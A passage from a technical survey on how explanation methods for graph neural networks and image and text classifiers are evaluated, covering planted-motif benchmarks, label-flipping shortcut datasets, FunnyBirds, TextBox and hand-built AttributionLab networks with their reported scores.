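where $x_v^{(\ell)}$ is the list for node $v$ after layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. After $L$ layers, a node's numbers depend only on nodes at most $L$ steps away. The network uses them to label single nodes, or pools them to label the whole graph.

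Explanations of GNNs usually score edges. GNNExplainer, an early and influential method, gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent so that the GNN still makes its original prediction on the weighted graph, and it penalises the total weight to keep the explanation small.

### The house test

Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer in 2019, along with a test that became standard. They generated a random graph and attached small fixed patterns, called motifs, to it. The best-known motif is a house, a square with a triangle on top, which has five nodes and six edges. The network must classify each node by whether it belongs to a house and, if so, whether it is at the top, middle or bottom. The six edges of the house serve as the correct explanation. Later versions plant a different motif for each class, and the network labels the whole graph.

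The benchmark's designers chose the whole house as the ground truth, but a network may need only part of it. Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021) found in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* that the triangle or the square alone gave the right prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. They show this for the left node where the wall meets the roof, which belongs to both shapes. If a network uses only the triangle, a correct explanation marks three of the house's six edges, so its recall is 50% and its F1 score is 0.67. If the network uses only the square, recall is 67% and F1 is 0.8. The experiment does not show which part the network uses when it sees the whole house.

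Himmelhuber and colleagues also criticise the usual metrics and compare ROC with precision-recall scores. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random motif edge scores higher than a random edge outside the motif. Suppose a graph has 300 edges and an explanation ranks 12 irrelevant edges first, followed by the six edges of the house motif. The ROC score is high, at $1 - 12/294 \approx 0.96$, even though the 12 top-ranked edges are all wrong. Average precision, which averages the precision at each motif edge down the ranking, is only about 0.22. The two scores differ so much because the motif is such a small part of the graph.

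Their third concern is how an explanation is finally presented. Someone has to cut the graded edge scores down to a small subgraph, which the network may label differently from the original graph. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) reports such label flips on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The network classified fragments responsible for toxicity as non-toxic when given them on their own, probably because its training data contained no pieces that small.

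As a remedy, Himmelhuber and colleagues propose searching for the smallest adequate motif for each trained network, which makes the ground truth depend on the network. For a house, the search can be exact because six edges have only 63 non-empty subsets. An explanation that highlights only the triangle would then get a full score if the triangle is adequate.

The smallest adequate motif is still only a sufficient subset. If both the triangle and the square are adequate, the search returns the triangle because it has fewer edges, even if the network relies mainly on the square. If the search covers only parts of the house, it can't find evidence elsewhere, such as the edge that connects the house to the rest of the graph. The remedy is clearly better than requiring all six edges, but the resulting motif is only a candidate for the model ground truth and needs a further test in the intact graph.

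### Four pitfalls

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) gives a broader critique that identifies four pitfalls, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises. One pitfall is redundant evidence. If a network can produce the correct output by detecting only part of a motif, there is no reason to expect an explainer to find the rest.

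Another pitfall is the bias term, a constant that the network adds to a class score whatever the input. Suppose one class contains motif A and the other contains motif B. The bias can make the network predict "A" by default and switch to "B" only when it detects motif B. A correct explanation then can't highlight motif A, because the network doesn't use it.

The third pitfall is that a trivial explanation may score well. Personalised PageRank, for example, never runs the GNN. It scores each node by how often a walker would visit it while following random edges and regularly jumping back to the node whose label needs explaining. In the house test, the starting node is inside the motif and few edges lead out, so the walker spends much of its time in the house. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a comparison of explainers for node classification, found that this method performed best on the synthetic benchmarks.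 A high score on them is therefore no evidence that an explainer's output reflects anything about the network.

The last pitfall is a weak or misaligned network. If the network classifies poorly, an explainer may miss the motif because the network never learned it. The architecture can also force the network to process nodes outside the motif, and a correct explanation then includes those nodes.

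Agarwal, Queen and colleagues accept these criticisms in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) and present a synthetic graph generator designed to avoid them. They report that current explainers fail on graphs with large ground-truth explanations. This could be a weakness of the explainers, but a small part of a motif is also more likely to be enough to predict the label when the motif is large. If the networks had learned only fragments of the motifs, the results would be much the same.

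### Three replacement benchmarks

Faber and colleagues don't reject ground truth, despite the title of their paper. The main alternative is to remove the explanation from a real graph and check whether the prediction changes. They object more strongly to this test because it fails when the graph contains redundant evidence. They recommend better synthetic data instead and offer three benchmarks, called infection, community and negative evidence.

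In the infection benchmark, a few nodes of a random graph carry the feature "infected". The network must label every other node with its distance to the nearest infected node, up to the number of layers in the network. The correct explanation is the shortest path between the two nodes. Faber and colleagues suggest scoring only nodes with a single shortest path, which removes one source of redundancy. This excludes most of the graph in the version described in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024), where 974 of 5,000 nodes have a unique path.

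This design is much better than the house motif. If a node is two steps from an infected one, removing either edge of the path changes the correct answer, so a network needs both edges. But the path isn't quite all the evidence, because to answer "two" rather than "one", the network must also establish that none of the node's neighbours is infected. An explanation that assigns some importance to the edges leading to healthy neighbours could therefore be right, but the benchmark would count it as wrong.

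The negative evidence benchmark tests whether an explainer can distinguish evidence against a class from parts of the graph that don't matter. GNNExplainer can't, and He and colleagues explain why. They prove that if raising an edge's weight always raises the score of the predicted class, the best weight for preserving the prediction is 1, and if it always lowers the score, the best weight is 0. Consider a network whose class score is

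$$z = 2w_1 - w_2 + 0\,w_3,$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the weights of three edges. GNNExplainer sets $w_1$ to 1 and $w_2$ to 0. With a small size penalty, it sets $w_3$ to 0 as well, because that edge adds to the size without helping the prediction. The edge that counts against the class and the edge that does nothing then look the same. The plain gradients are 2, −1 and 0, which separate all three. GNNExplainer can still find the negative edge if the user asks it to explain the opposite class.

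According to Chaszczewicz, no method solved all three benchmarks. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, both designed for graphs, did poorly, while gradient methods borrowed from image networks had mixed results. Even good scores on these data should be interpreted carefully. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) later used the infection task with several architectures. The true path was hard to see in example maps from even the explainers with the highest agreement scores.

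### A network that accepts the wrong motifs

While these benchmarks constrain what a network should learn, *GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) examines what it did learn by generating new graphs that get the highest possible score for a class. It also keeps the network's internal representation of each new graph close to the average for real members of the class, since the search otherwise tends to find strange graphs that reveal little about normal inputs.

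One of Wang and Shen's networks sorted graphs into five classes, one for each of four motifs with coloured nodes and one for graphs with none of them, with a test accuracy of 99.64%. The graph generated for the class House-X, a house with both diagonals drawn across its square, did not contain the right motif, yet the network gave it a probability of 1 of belonging to that class. Wang and Shen suspected that the network was only checking whether nodes of each colour had the right number of neighbours in the right colours.

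To test this, they found nine motifs that satisfy the suspected rule, including the real House-X, and attached each one to the same 5,000 base graphs. The network labelled 4,990 of the graphs with the real motif as House-X. For each of the eight wrong motifs, it also gave this label to between 2,749 and 4,403 of the 5,000 graphs, or 66% on average. It correctly put the rest in the class without a motif.

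This fits how message passing works. After one layer, a node has information about its neighbours but not about whether they are joined to each other. The network had evidently learned more than neighbour counts, since it rejected a third of the wrong graphs, but it had not learned the exact motif. Ordinary test graphs rarely or never contain such near misses, so its accuracy on them stayed high.

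The experiment also reveals a problem separate from low coverage. Every edge of House-X adds to some node's neighbour count, so the network may well use all of them. An explanation that marks the whole motif could then be correct and get a perfect score, but still mislead readers into thinking that the network recognises House-X.

Wang and Shen also found signs of the bias pitfall. On MUTAG, their generated graph for the class "non-mutagenic" contained no special pattern but still got a probability of 1. Further experiments supported their suspicion that this class was the network's default.

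### Removing the motif and training again

Amara and colleagues propose a way to check whether a planted motif matters to a network. They remove the edges that an explanation ranks highest, fine-tune the network on the reduced graphs, and measure its test accuracy. Fine-tuning adapts the network to graphs with missing edges, so any remaining drop in accuracy should come from lost information.

Amara and colleagues tested this on graphs that contain either house or grid motifs, which make up about 6.5% of the edges. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed only edges outside the motifs, so a simple deletion test would have wrongly marked those edges as important. With fine-tuning, removing those edges did not lower accuracy, while removing the motif edges lowered it sharply. They conclude that the planted explanations contain crucial information for the model.

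That is good evidence that the label depends on something in the motif, but it does not show that the network uses every motif edge. If a network recognised houses by the roof alone, deleting the whole house would also delete the roof, and accuracy would fall just as sharply. Deleting only the roof would be a more informative test. But if the network were then fine-tuned, it could learn to use the square instead, and its recovered accuracy would hide the original network's dependence on the roof.

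Amara and colleagues used the same procedure to compare explainers on six datasets. Several, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, did no better than choosing edges at random. Random choice is a strong baseline here because deleting one edge may spoil a motif. Deleting a fifth of all edges at random leaves a six-edge house intact only about 26% of the time ($0.8^6$). On every dataset except one, random deletion reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the planted motif did.

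### Networks that supply their own explanations

A self-explaining GNN seems to avoid this difficulty. Its extractor selects a subgraph, and its classifier predicts the label from that subgraph alone. The subgraph is the explanation, so it looks faithful by design.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show how this can fail. In their example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node, and the label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor sees the full graph, so it can count the colours and pass on the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to read the colour it receives. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation highlights a node that appears in every graph and omits the red and blue nodes that determined the answer.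 Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for several existing designs, such solutions reach the lowest possible error, so good performance can't rule them out.

They then trained three network designs on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations that they had chosen, such as background pixels for handwritten digits turned into graphs. In 11 of the 12 cases, the explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 score above 92%, and accuracy never fell by more than about two percentage points. They also trained networks whose explanations closely matched the human-defined ground truth even though the networks also relied on other features. An explanation can therefore score highly against a planted motif even when it omits part of what the network uses.

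Azzolin and colleagues also found such explanations without manipulation, although they encouraged very small explanations in these runs. On the digits, one design reached 87% accuracy while highlighting background pixels, and another reached 95% and correctly highlighted the digit.

Common faithfulness tests can miss the problem. If the extractor has selected the green node and a test deletes everything else, no red or blue nodes remain. Blue then doesn't outnumber red, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays the same. The proposed alternative, the extension sufficiency test, checks the prediction on many subgraphs of the input that contain the explanation. One of them may contain only the green node and one blue node, which changes the prediction and shows that the explanation is unfaithful.

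With 50 trials per graph, the new test rejected 48% to 49% of the planted explanations in the red-and-blue example. A test that replaced the rest of the graph with part of another graph rejected at most 3%. The new test can also reject a good explanation when an unfamiliar graph confuses the network, and it can't detect irrelevant parts of an explanation. For example, one network trained on sentences always gave the entire graph as its explanation, and the test never rejected it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) adds that explanations that meet strict definitions of faithfulness can be prohibitively large and are intractable to find.

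### Scoring explanations without a planted motif

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) did not use planted motifs as ground truth, because a network may have learned patterns that differ from the ones people define. They compared eight explainers on ten tasks, with about two million explanations. One of their datasets contains the standard house motifs, but they did not score explanations against them.

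Their measure of faithfulness, pertinence, deletes edges in the order the explanation ranks them until the prediction changes, with a limit of 100 deletions. It compares the network's output along the way with its output when edges disappear in random order. If the prediction changes after $K$ deletions, the score against one random order is

$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\bigl[C_{\text{expl}}(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k)\bigr],$$

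where $C(k)$ is the output after $k$ deletions and the bracket counts 1 when the explanation's order has lowered the output further. The final score averages over many random orders. For node classification, integrated gradients scored 0.87 on edges and the simpler input-times-gradient method 0.86. GNNExplainer scored 0.54 and GraphMask, another method designed for graphs, 0.43. Nerini and colleagues recommend input-times-gradient for most tasks, since it is also about a hundred times faster than integrated gradients.

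Amara and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with gradient methods near the bottom and GNNExplainer among the better ones. The two studies used mostly different datasets and tasks, but they also measured different things. Pertinence tests the original network on graphs that may be unlike its training data, while fine-tuning tests whether an adapted network can still predict the label. Pertinence is more relevant for judging an explanation of one fixed network, provided that the deletions don't change the network's predictions simply by making the graphs unlike its training data.

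Pertinence also relies on an assumption about redundant evidence, even though it needs no mask. Suppose a large graph contains two houses, either of which is enough for the prediction, and a house stops counting once it loses an edge. If an explanation lists all six edges of one house before those of the other, the prediction changes only at the seventh deletion. Ties count as failures, so the explanation scores 1/7 if the random deletions have changed nothing by then. If another explanation marks the same twelve edges but starts with one from each house, the prediction changes at the second deletion and the explanation scores 1/2.

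## Datasets that force or measure which features a network uses

A planted motif is an uncertain ground truth because the network may use only part of it, or may get the label from something else in the graph. Masks drawn around squares have the same problem. A designer can prevent the network from getting the label elsewhere by making everything except the planted evidence useless for predicting it.

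### Changing the labels

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this with ordinary images. Its running example is a set of X-rays labelled by whether the patient has cancer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise.
2. Edit the image in a way that depends on the new label. For example, add a watermark to every image whose new label is positive and leave the others unchanged.
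3. Train a network to predict the new labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on new images prepared in the same way. If the accuracy is above $\max(r, 1-r)$, the network must be using the watermark.

To see why, take any network that ignores the watermark, and suppose its answer matches the original label on a share $q$ of the images. Where it matches, it is right about the new label with probability $r$. Where it doesn't match, it is right with probability $1-r$. Its expected accuracy on the new labels is therefore

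$$qr + (1-q)(1-r) \le \max(r, 1-r),$$

because a weighted average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. With $r = 0.8$, even a perfect cancer detector gets only 80% of the new labels right, so a network that reaches 95% must be using the watermark. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are coin flips, and the cancer detector does no better than chance.

A network could also exceed the limit by luck on a small test set. With $r = 0.5$ and 200 test images, a network that ignores the watermark has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60% accuracy and practically no chance of reaching 95%.

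The mask for this test has to include places where an edit could have appeared but did not. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top, and a correct attribution map would then highlight that space. Zhou and colleagues call the pixels that one edit changes its effective region. They use the joint effective region as the mask, which is the union of these regions over all the edits that the image could have received:

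$$M(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x),$$

where $\phi_l(x)$ is the effective region of edit $l$ on image $x$.

### Two earlier datasets

Two earlier studies planted evidence without changing the labels. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained networks on images that combine an object from one photograph with the background of another. They compared attributions between pairs of networks and pairs of inputs, knowing which features should matter more. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. Because the network was accurate when shown only the background, they treated the background as the only correct explanation.

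Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the dog and bird data and found that it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. Because the evidence was redundant, a map that highlighted the animal could also be right. They make a similar objection to Yang and Kim, who expect an object that matches the label to receive high attribution when the task is to classify the background. If the background determines the label, the network may not use the object. Yang and Kim did test whether their networks depended on the intended features, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the test images were unlike the training data, and that difference alone could have caused wrong answers.

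Both datasets also leak information through the shape of the cut-out. A dog-shaped hole in a photograph still shows that there was a dog. A map that traces the dog's outline might therefore correctly explain a network that uses the edge of the background.

### Bird photographs with random labels

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused birds, such as two species of tern. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair of species, with $r = 0.5$. They applied one of five edits to the positive images: blurring the outer part, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a vertical stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or adding a watermark. The network exceeded 95% accuracy in 70% of the runs.

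They then measured what share of the total absolute attribution fell inside the joint effective region. They expected almost all of it to fall there. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69%. The regions covered 40% of the image, so a map that spread its scores evenly would have reached 40%. Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM and LIME did worse.

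Most methods detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks checked for a watermark and predicted the negative class by default when there was none. Zhou and colleagues also computed attribution maps at several stages of training. A network must depend more on the edit as its accuracy rises, but only SHAP on watermarked images consistently attributed more to the edited region as training progressed.

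In a further experiment they raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1, which made the bird's species informative again. This left no single correct attribution, so they used the Shapley value to derive an expected range. If the network has perfect accuracy, the edit should get at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit. But this formula measures how well the features could predict the label, which can differ from how much the network uses them. At $r = 1$, the formula would assign at least half of the credit to the watermark even if the network classified perfectly by the bird and ignored the watermark. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has counterintuitive consequences, but their results at $r = 0.5$ don't depend on it.

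### Containment and coverage

High accuracy on the changed labels proves that the network uses something in the region. Zhou and colleagues infer that it uses nothing outside the region. Like the uninformative backgrounds in the shapes dataset, this containment justifies testing an explanation's precision, but not requiring the explanation to cover the whole region.

Containment is a reasonable assumption for the watermark but less certain for the blurred images, where the untouched centre can show whether the original photograph was in focus. Although the centre alone predicts nothing, it could help a network interpret the surrounding blur, so a correct map might assign the centre some importance.

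Even for the watermark, the guarantee doesn't establish how much of the region the network uses. The watermark consists of the letters "IMG" and four random digits, placed at random within a larger rectangle, and the region includes every position it could take. A network may need only the letter "I". A map highlighting only that letter would correctly score 100% on the share of attribution inside the region, but its recall would be tiny.

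One of Zhou and colleagues' text experiments does reward coverage. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They trained two-stage networks, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those. They say that a selection must contain at least one article to avoid being misleading, but they also consider it desirable to include as many as possible, and they report recall over all the articles. Every article in a review gives the same information, so selecting one out of ten would be enough to predict the label but would have a recall of 10%.

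Most of the networks scored almost perfectly on both precision and recall. However, Zhou and colleagues had trained the selectors to pick a fixed share of the words, between 7% and 15%, and articles made up 7.9% of the text. A more informative exception was a network that mostly selected the first few words of each review and missed many articles. Its accuracy was still above 97%, so part of the marked evidence was evidently enough to classify the reviews.

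They also examined attention weights. Some networks use these weights to combine information from different words, and some researchers read them as explanations. In a network with over 97% accuracy, the articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their share of the text. The weights therefore performed poorly as an explanation, but the network could still have used the articles. It mixes information between words before the attention step, so attention to a neighbouring word can carry information about an article.

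### Planted words

With a single planted word, containment and coverage are almost the same thing, because an explanation that scores whole words can't mark half of one. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used this in a test for text classifiers. They took three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments, and added synthetic examples that made each about 20% larger. The synthetic examples contain special words that occur nowhere in the original text, and these words determine the label in one of three ways:

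- **Single word.** One special word means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Word in context.** The same words determine the label only if a third special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both words are present, and their order determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues verified the shortcut with a test set in which every example contained it. Networks trained on the mixed data averaged over 99.9% accuracy, while those trained only on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the text predicted the label. Training on the mixed data reduced accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 percentage points.

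They scored explanations by precision among the top $k$ words, where $k$ is the number of words in the shortcut, and by how far down the ranking one must go to find them all. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that earlier work had judged too simple did remarkably well on the language model BERT. Details such as the baseline for integrated gradients and the way the numbers representing a word are combined into one score had a large effect.

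The single-word results are the most reliable. For the other two shortcuts, the score is valid only if the network uses both words, and the accuracy checks don't establish that it does. Every example in the synthetic test set for the word-in-context shortcut includes the context word, so a network that ignored that word could still classify every example correctly. A correct explanation might then rank only one of the two words highly and score 50%. Bastings and colleagues made this less likely by also inserting one of the words alone into some original training texts without changing the label. A test set without the context word would show whether this worked.

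### Raising the dose

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied how much a network could gain from a planted cue. The cue was a coloured block in a fixed position, with one colour per class. They added it to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and trained a separate network at each level. They measured each network's reliance on the block as the difference in accuracy between clean images and a set of images in which the block appeared as often as in training.

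The test is for methods that score concepts, such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses", instead of pixels. Tokas and colleagues propose a method that finds pictures containing a concept, hides the matching region and records the change in the network's output. The more a network relies on the block, the lower the average attribution to real concepts should be. Their method's correlation with the accuracy difference was 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes, compared with 0.27 and −0.42 for TCAV, an older method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction in the network's internal representation.

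This design can show whether an explanation responds to gradual changes in a network, which a single planted cue can't. But the coloured block is not one of the concepts, so the test measures only the decline of the real evidence, and a method could pass without pointing to the block.

### Removing parts of a bird

Another approach is to let the network learn freely and then measure what it uses. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of 50 artificial bird species for this purpose. Every bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, each in one of several designs, and each species has a unique combination. A program renders the birds in 3D among random background objects, so it can produce the same picture without the beak, for example, and show what was behind it.

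A network rarely needs all five parts. There are nine tails and six types of wings, which give 54 combinations for 50 species. If the species are a random sample of the possible designs, about 40% of them share their wings and tail with no other species. One of the scores in Hesse and colleagues takes this into account. Let $P$ be the parts that an explanation marks as important, and let $S_1, S_2, \dots$ be the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species. The score is

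$$\max_i \frac{|P \cap S_i|}{|S_i|}.$$

If the wings and tail identify the species, an explanation that marks only those parts gets the full score of 1. Its coverage would be 40% if it were compared with a mask of all five parts.

This largely removes the penalty for incomplete coverage, but the sufficient sets still come from the dataset. An explanation that marks the wings and tail gets a full score even if the network uses the beak and feet. Two further scores therefore test the network itself. One checks that the prediction stays the same when the bird is rendered with only the marked parts, and the other checks that it changes when those parts are removed. Another score, single deletion, removes one part at a time and compares the drops in the class score with the explanation's ranking of the parts. A value of 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement.

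The table shows results for some of the 24 combinations of network and explanation method. RISE averages the network's responses to many randomly masked copies of the image, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches.

| Network and method | Sufficient sets | Same prediction with marked parts only | Different prediction without marked parts | Single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
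| VGG16, integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Vision transformer, RISE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| BagNet, its own explanation | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Most methods found a useful set of parts but ranked them poorly. Hesse and colleagues say this may be because the methods don't measure relative importance reliably, or because a map with one score per feature is too simple to describe the network.

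The low values may also come from a flaw in the test. It deletes one part at a time and so assumes that the network processes each part independently, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. If the wings and the tail are redundant, the test ranks both as unimportant, as occlusion did in the earlier example with two cues. Integrated gradients would assign importance to both and score low, even though that answer is defensible. The low values are therefore weaker evidence against the methods than the first three columns.

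Removing parts normally creates images unlike anything in the training data. FunnyBirds avoids this by removing random parts from half of the training images and accepting every species that fits the remaining parts. This training also encourages a network to learn all five parts, since any of them may be missing, whereas a network trained only on complete birds might learn just two. The results therefore apply to networks whose training discouraged relying on only a few parts, the behaviour that makes coverage scores misleading.

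### One region or several

In a typical test with a planted cue, the network needs only one part of the image. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tests whether attribution methods still work when a prediction depends on several objects. Its TextBox images are 64×64 pixels with a black background. Each has an A, a B or no letter, and may also have a large box, a small box or both, which makes twelve possible combinations.

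The labels follow one of seven rules. In the simple rules, the label depends only on the large box or only on the letter. One complex rule gives label 1 only if both boxes are present. Others are conditional, for example:

- If the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it.
- If the large box is absent, the label is 1 for the letter B and 0 for A.

Kim and colleagues check accuracy separately for every combination of objects that has a label under the rule. Many combinations differ in only one object, so this shows which objects change the network's answer. The pictures are familiar to the network because the training data include the same combinations. Accuracy was 100% on every combination for the simple rules and at least 90% for the complex ones.

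They scored the maps by the share of attribution on the relevant objects, with 50% as the threshold for passing, and separately by the share on irrelevant objects. Most methods passed on average under the simple rules, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. All methods did worse under the complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, a related propagation method, only just reached the threshold on average. With one exception, no method passed on every combination for any complex rule.

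Adding an irrelevant object to a picture also drew attribution away from the relevant ones, even under a simple rule. Integrated gradients maps highlighted nearly every object regardless of the rule, so a reader couldn't have used them to tell the rules apart. Using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds lowered the scores further.

These tests are a better basis for measuring coverage than a mask around a single object. When the rule requires both boxes, removing either one changes the answer, so an explanation that omits a box is incomplete. But an explanation need not include every pixel of a box, because a network can tell the large box from the small one by an edge longer than four pixels. The overlap scores that Kim and colleagues also report may therefore penalise a correct map that marks only part of a box.

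The conditional rules are less clear. For a picture with both boxes and the letter B, the rule above gives label 1, and Kim and colleagues mark both boxes as relevant. But if the large box is removed, the letter determines the label, which is still 1. Only removing the small box changes the label. A method that assigns no relevance to the large box is right about the effect of removing it but scores lower, because the mask follows the way the rule is written. Some of the poor results under complex rules may come from such cases.

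Testing a network already trained on photographs requires covering or replacing part of the image, and the resulting picture can be unfamiliar to the network. FunnyBirds and TextBox do not solve this problem. Tokas and colleagues choose among seven fillings for each image, including blur, noise and solid colours, and note that a flat black patch may itself influence a network.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

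In all of these tests, the researchers know which cue they planted, but users usually have to search for an unknown one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

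To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the planted class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% did, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. They then made three comparisons:

- **Known cue.** Does the spurious network's map highlight the cue when it is in the picture?
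- **Unknown cue.** Do the spurious and normal networks' maps differ on pictures without the cue? If they look alike, nothing warns the user.
- **False alarm.** Does the normal network's map also highlight the cue, although the network ignores it?

Attribution maps could reveal a visible cue such as a tag if the user already suspected it, but they were less effective for a blurred background. When the cue was unknown, none of the methods reliably identified the network that relied on it. Some maps also highlighted cues that the normal network did not use.

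Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about possible spurious cues, none of the explanations helped participants detect that the classifier relied on them. With a warning, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues.

The comparison for unknown cues is demanding because it uses only pictures without the cue. In practice, users may examine some pictures that contain the cue, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues could find the source tag on the horses. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much explanations differ between spurious and normal networks, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. Detection requires a measurable difference, but a person without a normal version of the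 network for comparison may not notice it.

Looking at many saliency maps together improves the chances of finding a shortcut. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, divide each picture into named segments, such as "mane" or "hooves", and average the attribution for each name over the dataset. They placed watermarks in random corners of zebra pictures and trained a network to tell zebras from horses. The watermark had the highest average attribution, 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane. The method can expose a cue that appears in few pictures and barely affects accuracy, provided the segmentation program gives the cue its own segment.

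*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) addresses cues that people can't see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. The method ranks image regions by average attribution for three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. If the tested network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's ranking does, the tested network may be using the same cues as the sex predictor. Users of the method don't need to know where the cue is, but they must suspect that sex matters and have the data to train the other two networks.

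Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before relying on it, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. A method that misses a planted watermark is unlikely to find a real one. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because readers can see that a tag, stripe or watermark is out of place once a map highlights it, but would see nothing odd in a map that highlights one corner of a square.

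## Networks whose use of the input is known by construction

A planted watermark can show that a network uses something in a marked region, but not how much of the region it uses. This uncertainty arises because the network learns its features during training. Researchers can avoid the uncertainty by setting the weights by hand. They then know what the network computes for every input, so the designed ground truth and the model ground truth are the same.

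Zhang and colleagues trained a network that seemed to use only half of the evidence they had designed for it. They then built AttributionLab, a test environment that pairs synthetic images with networks whose weights they chose themselves.

### A network that counts colours

Each image in the main task has a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20) and four patches, each a triangle, square or circle. Every patch has its own colour, but only about half of its pixels have that colour, and the rest match the background. The network must identify the colour with the most pixels.

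The network consists of ReLU units. A small group of them tests whether an integer $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr).$$

If $x$ is at most $i$, both inner terms are zero. If $x$ is larger, they differ by exactly 1. Subtracting two such tests gives a detector for a single integer $N$:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr).$$

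For $N = 127$, the inputs 126, 127 and 128 give $0-0$, $1-0$ and $1-1$, so only 127 produces a 1. A colour detector for the target colour $(R, G, B)$ combines three integer detectors:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\bigr).$$

The sum reaches 3 only if all three values match, so the detector gives 1 for the target colour and 0 for any other.

Convolutional layers then add up each detector's outputs over the image. The simplest version of this accumulator gives every pixel a weight of 1. Trained networks rarely have such uniform weights, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version in which several kernels look at the same pixels with different weights $w_{ij}$, and a second layer combines their outputs with weights $m_i$. The result is still a plain count if

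$$\sum_i m_i w_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{for every pixel } j.$$

Finally, a softmax turns the counts $n_1, \dots, n_4$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{n_k} / \sum_j e^{n_j}$.

Zhang and colleagues designed the network to have two properties. Sensitivity means that adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output, and symmetry means that every such pixel changes it equally. A network with these properties can't rely on only one corner of a patch. The ground truth is therefore +1 for pixels of the winning colour, −1 for pixels of the other three colours and 0 for the background.

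The symmetry is exact for the counts but not for the probabilities. Adding a pixel of colour $j$ lowers the winner's probability roughly in proportion to $p_j$. If the second most common colour has ten more pixels than the third, adding a pixel of the second has about $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times the effect of adding a pixel of the third. Giving both colours −1 therefore gives the correct direction of the effect but not its size.

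### How the attribution methods scored

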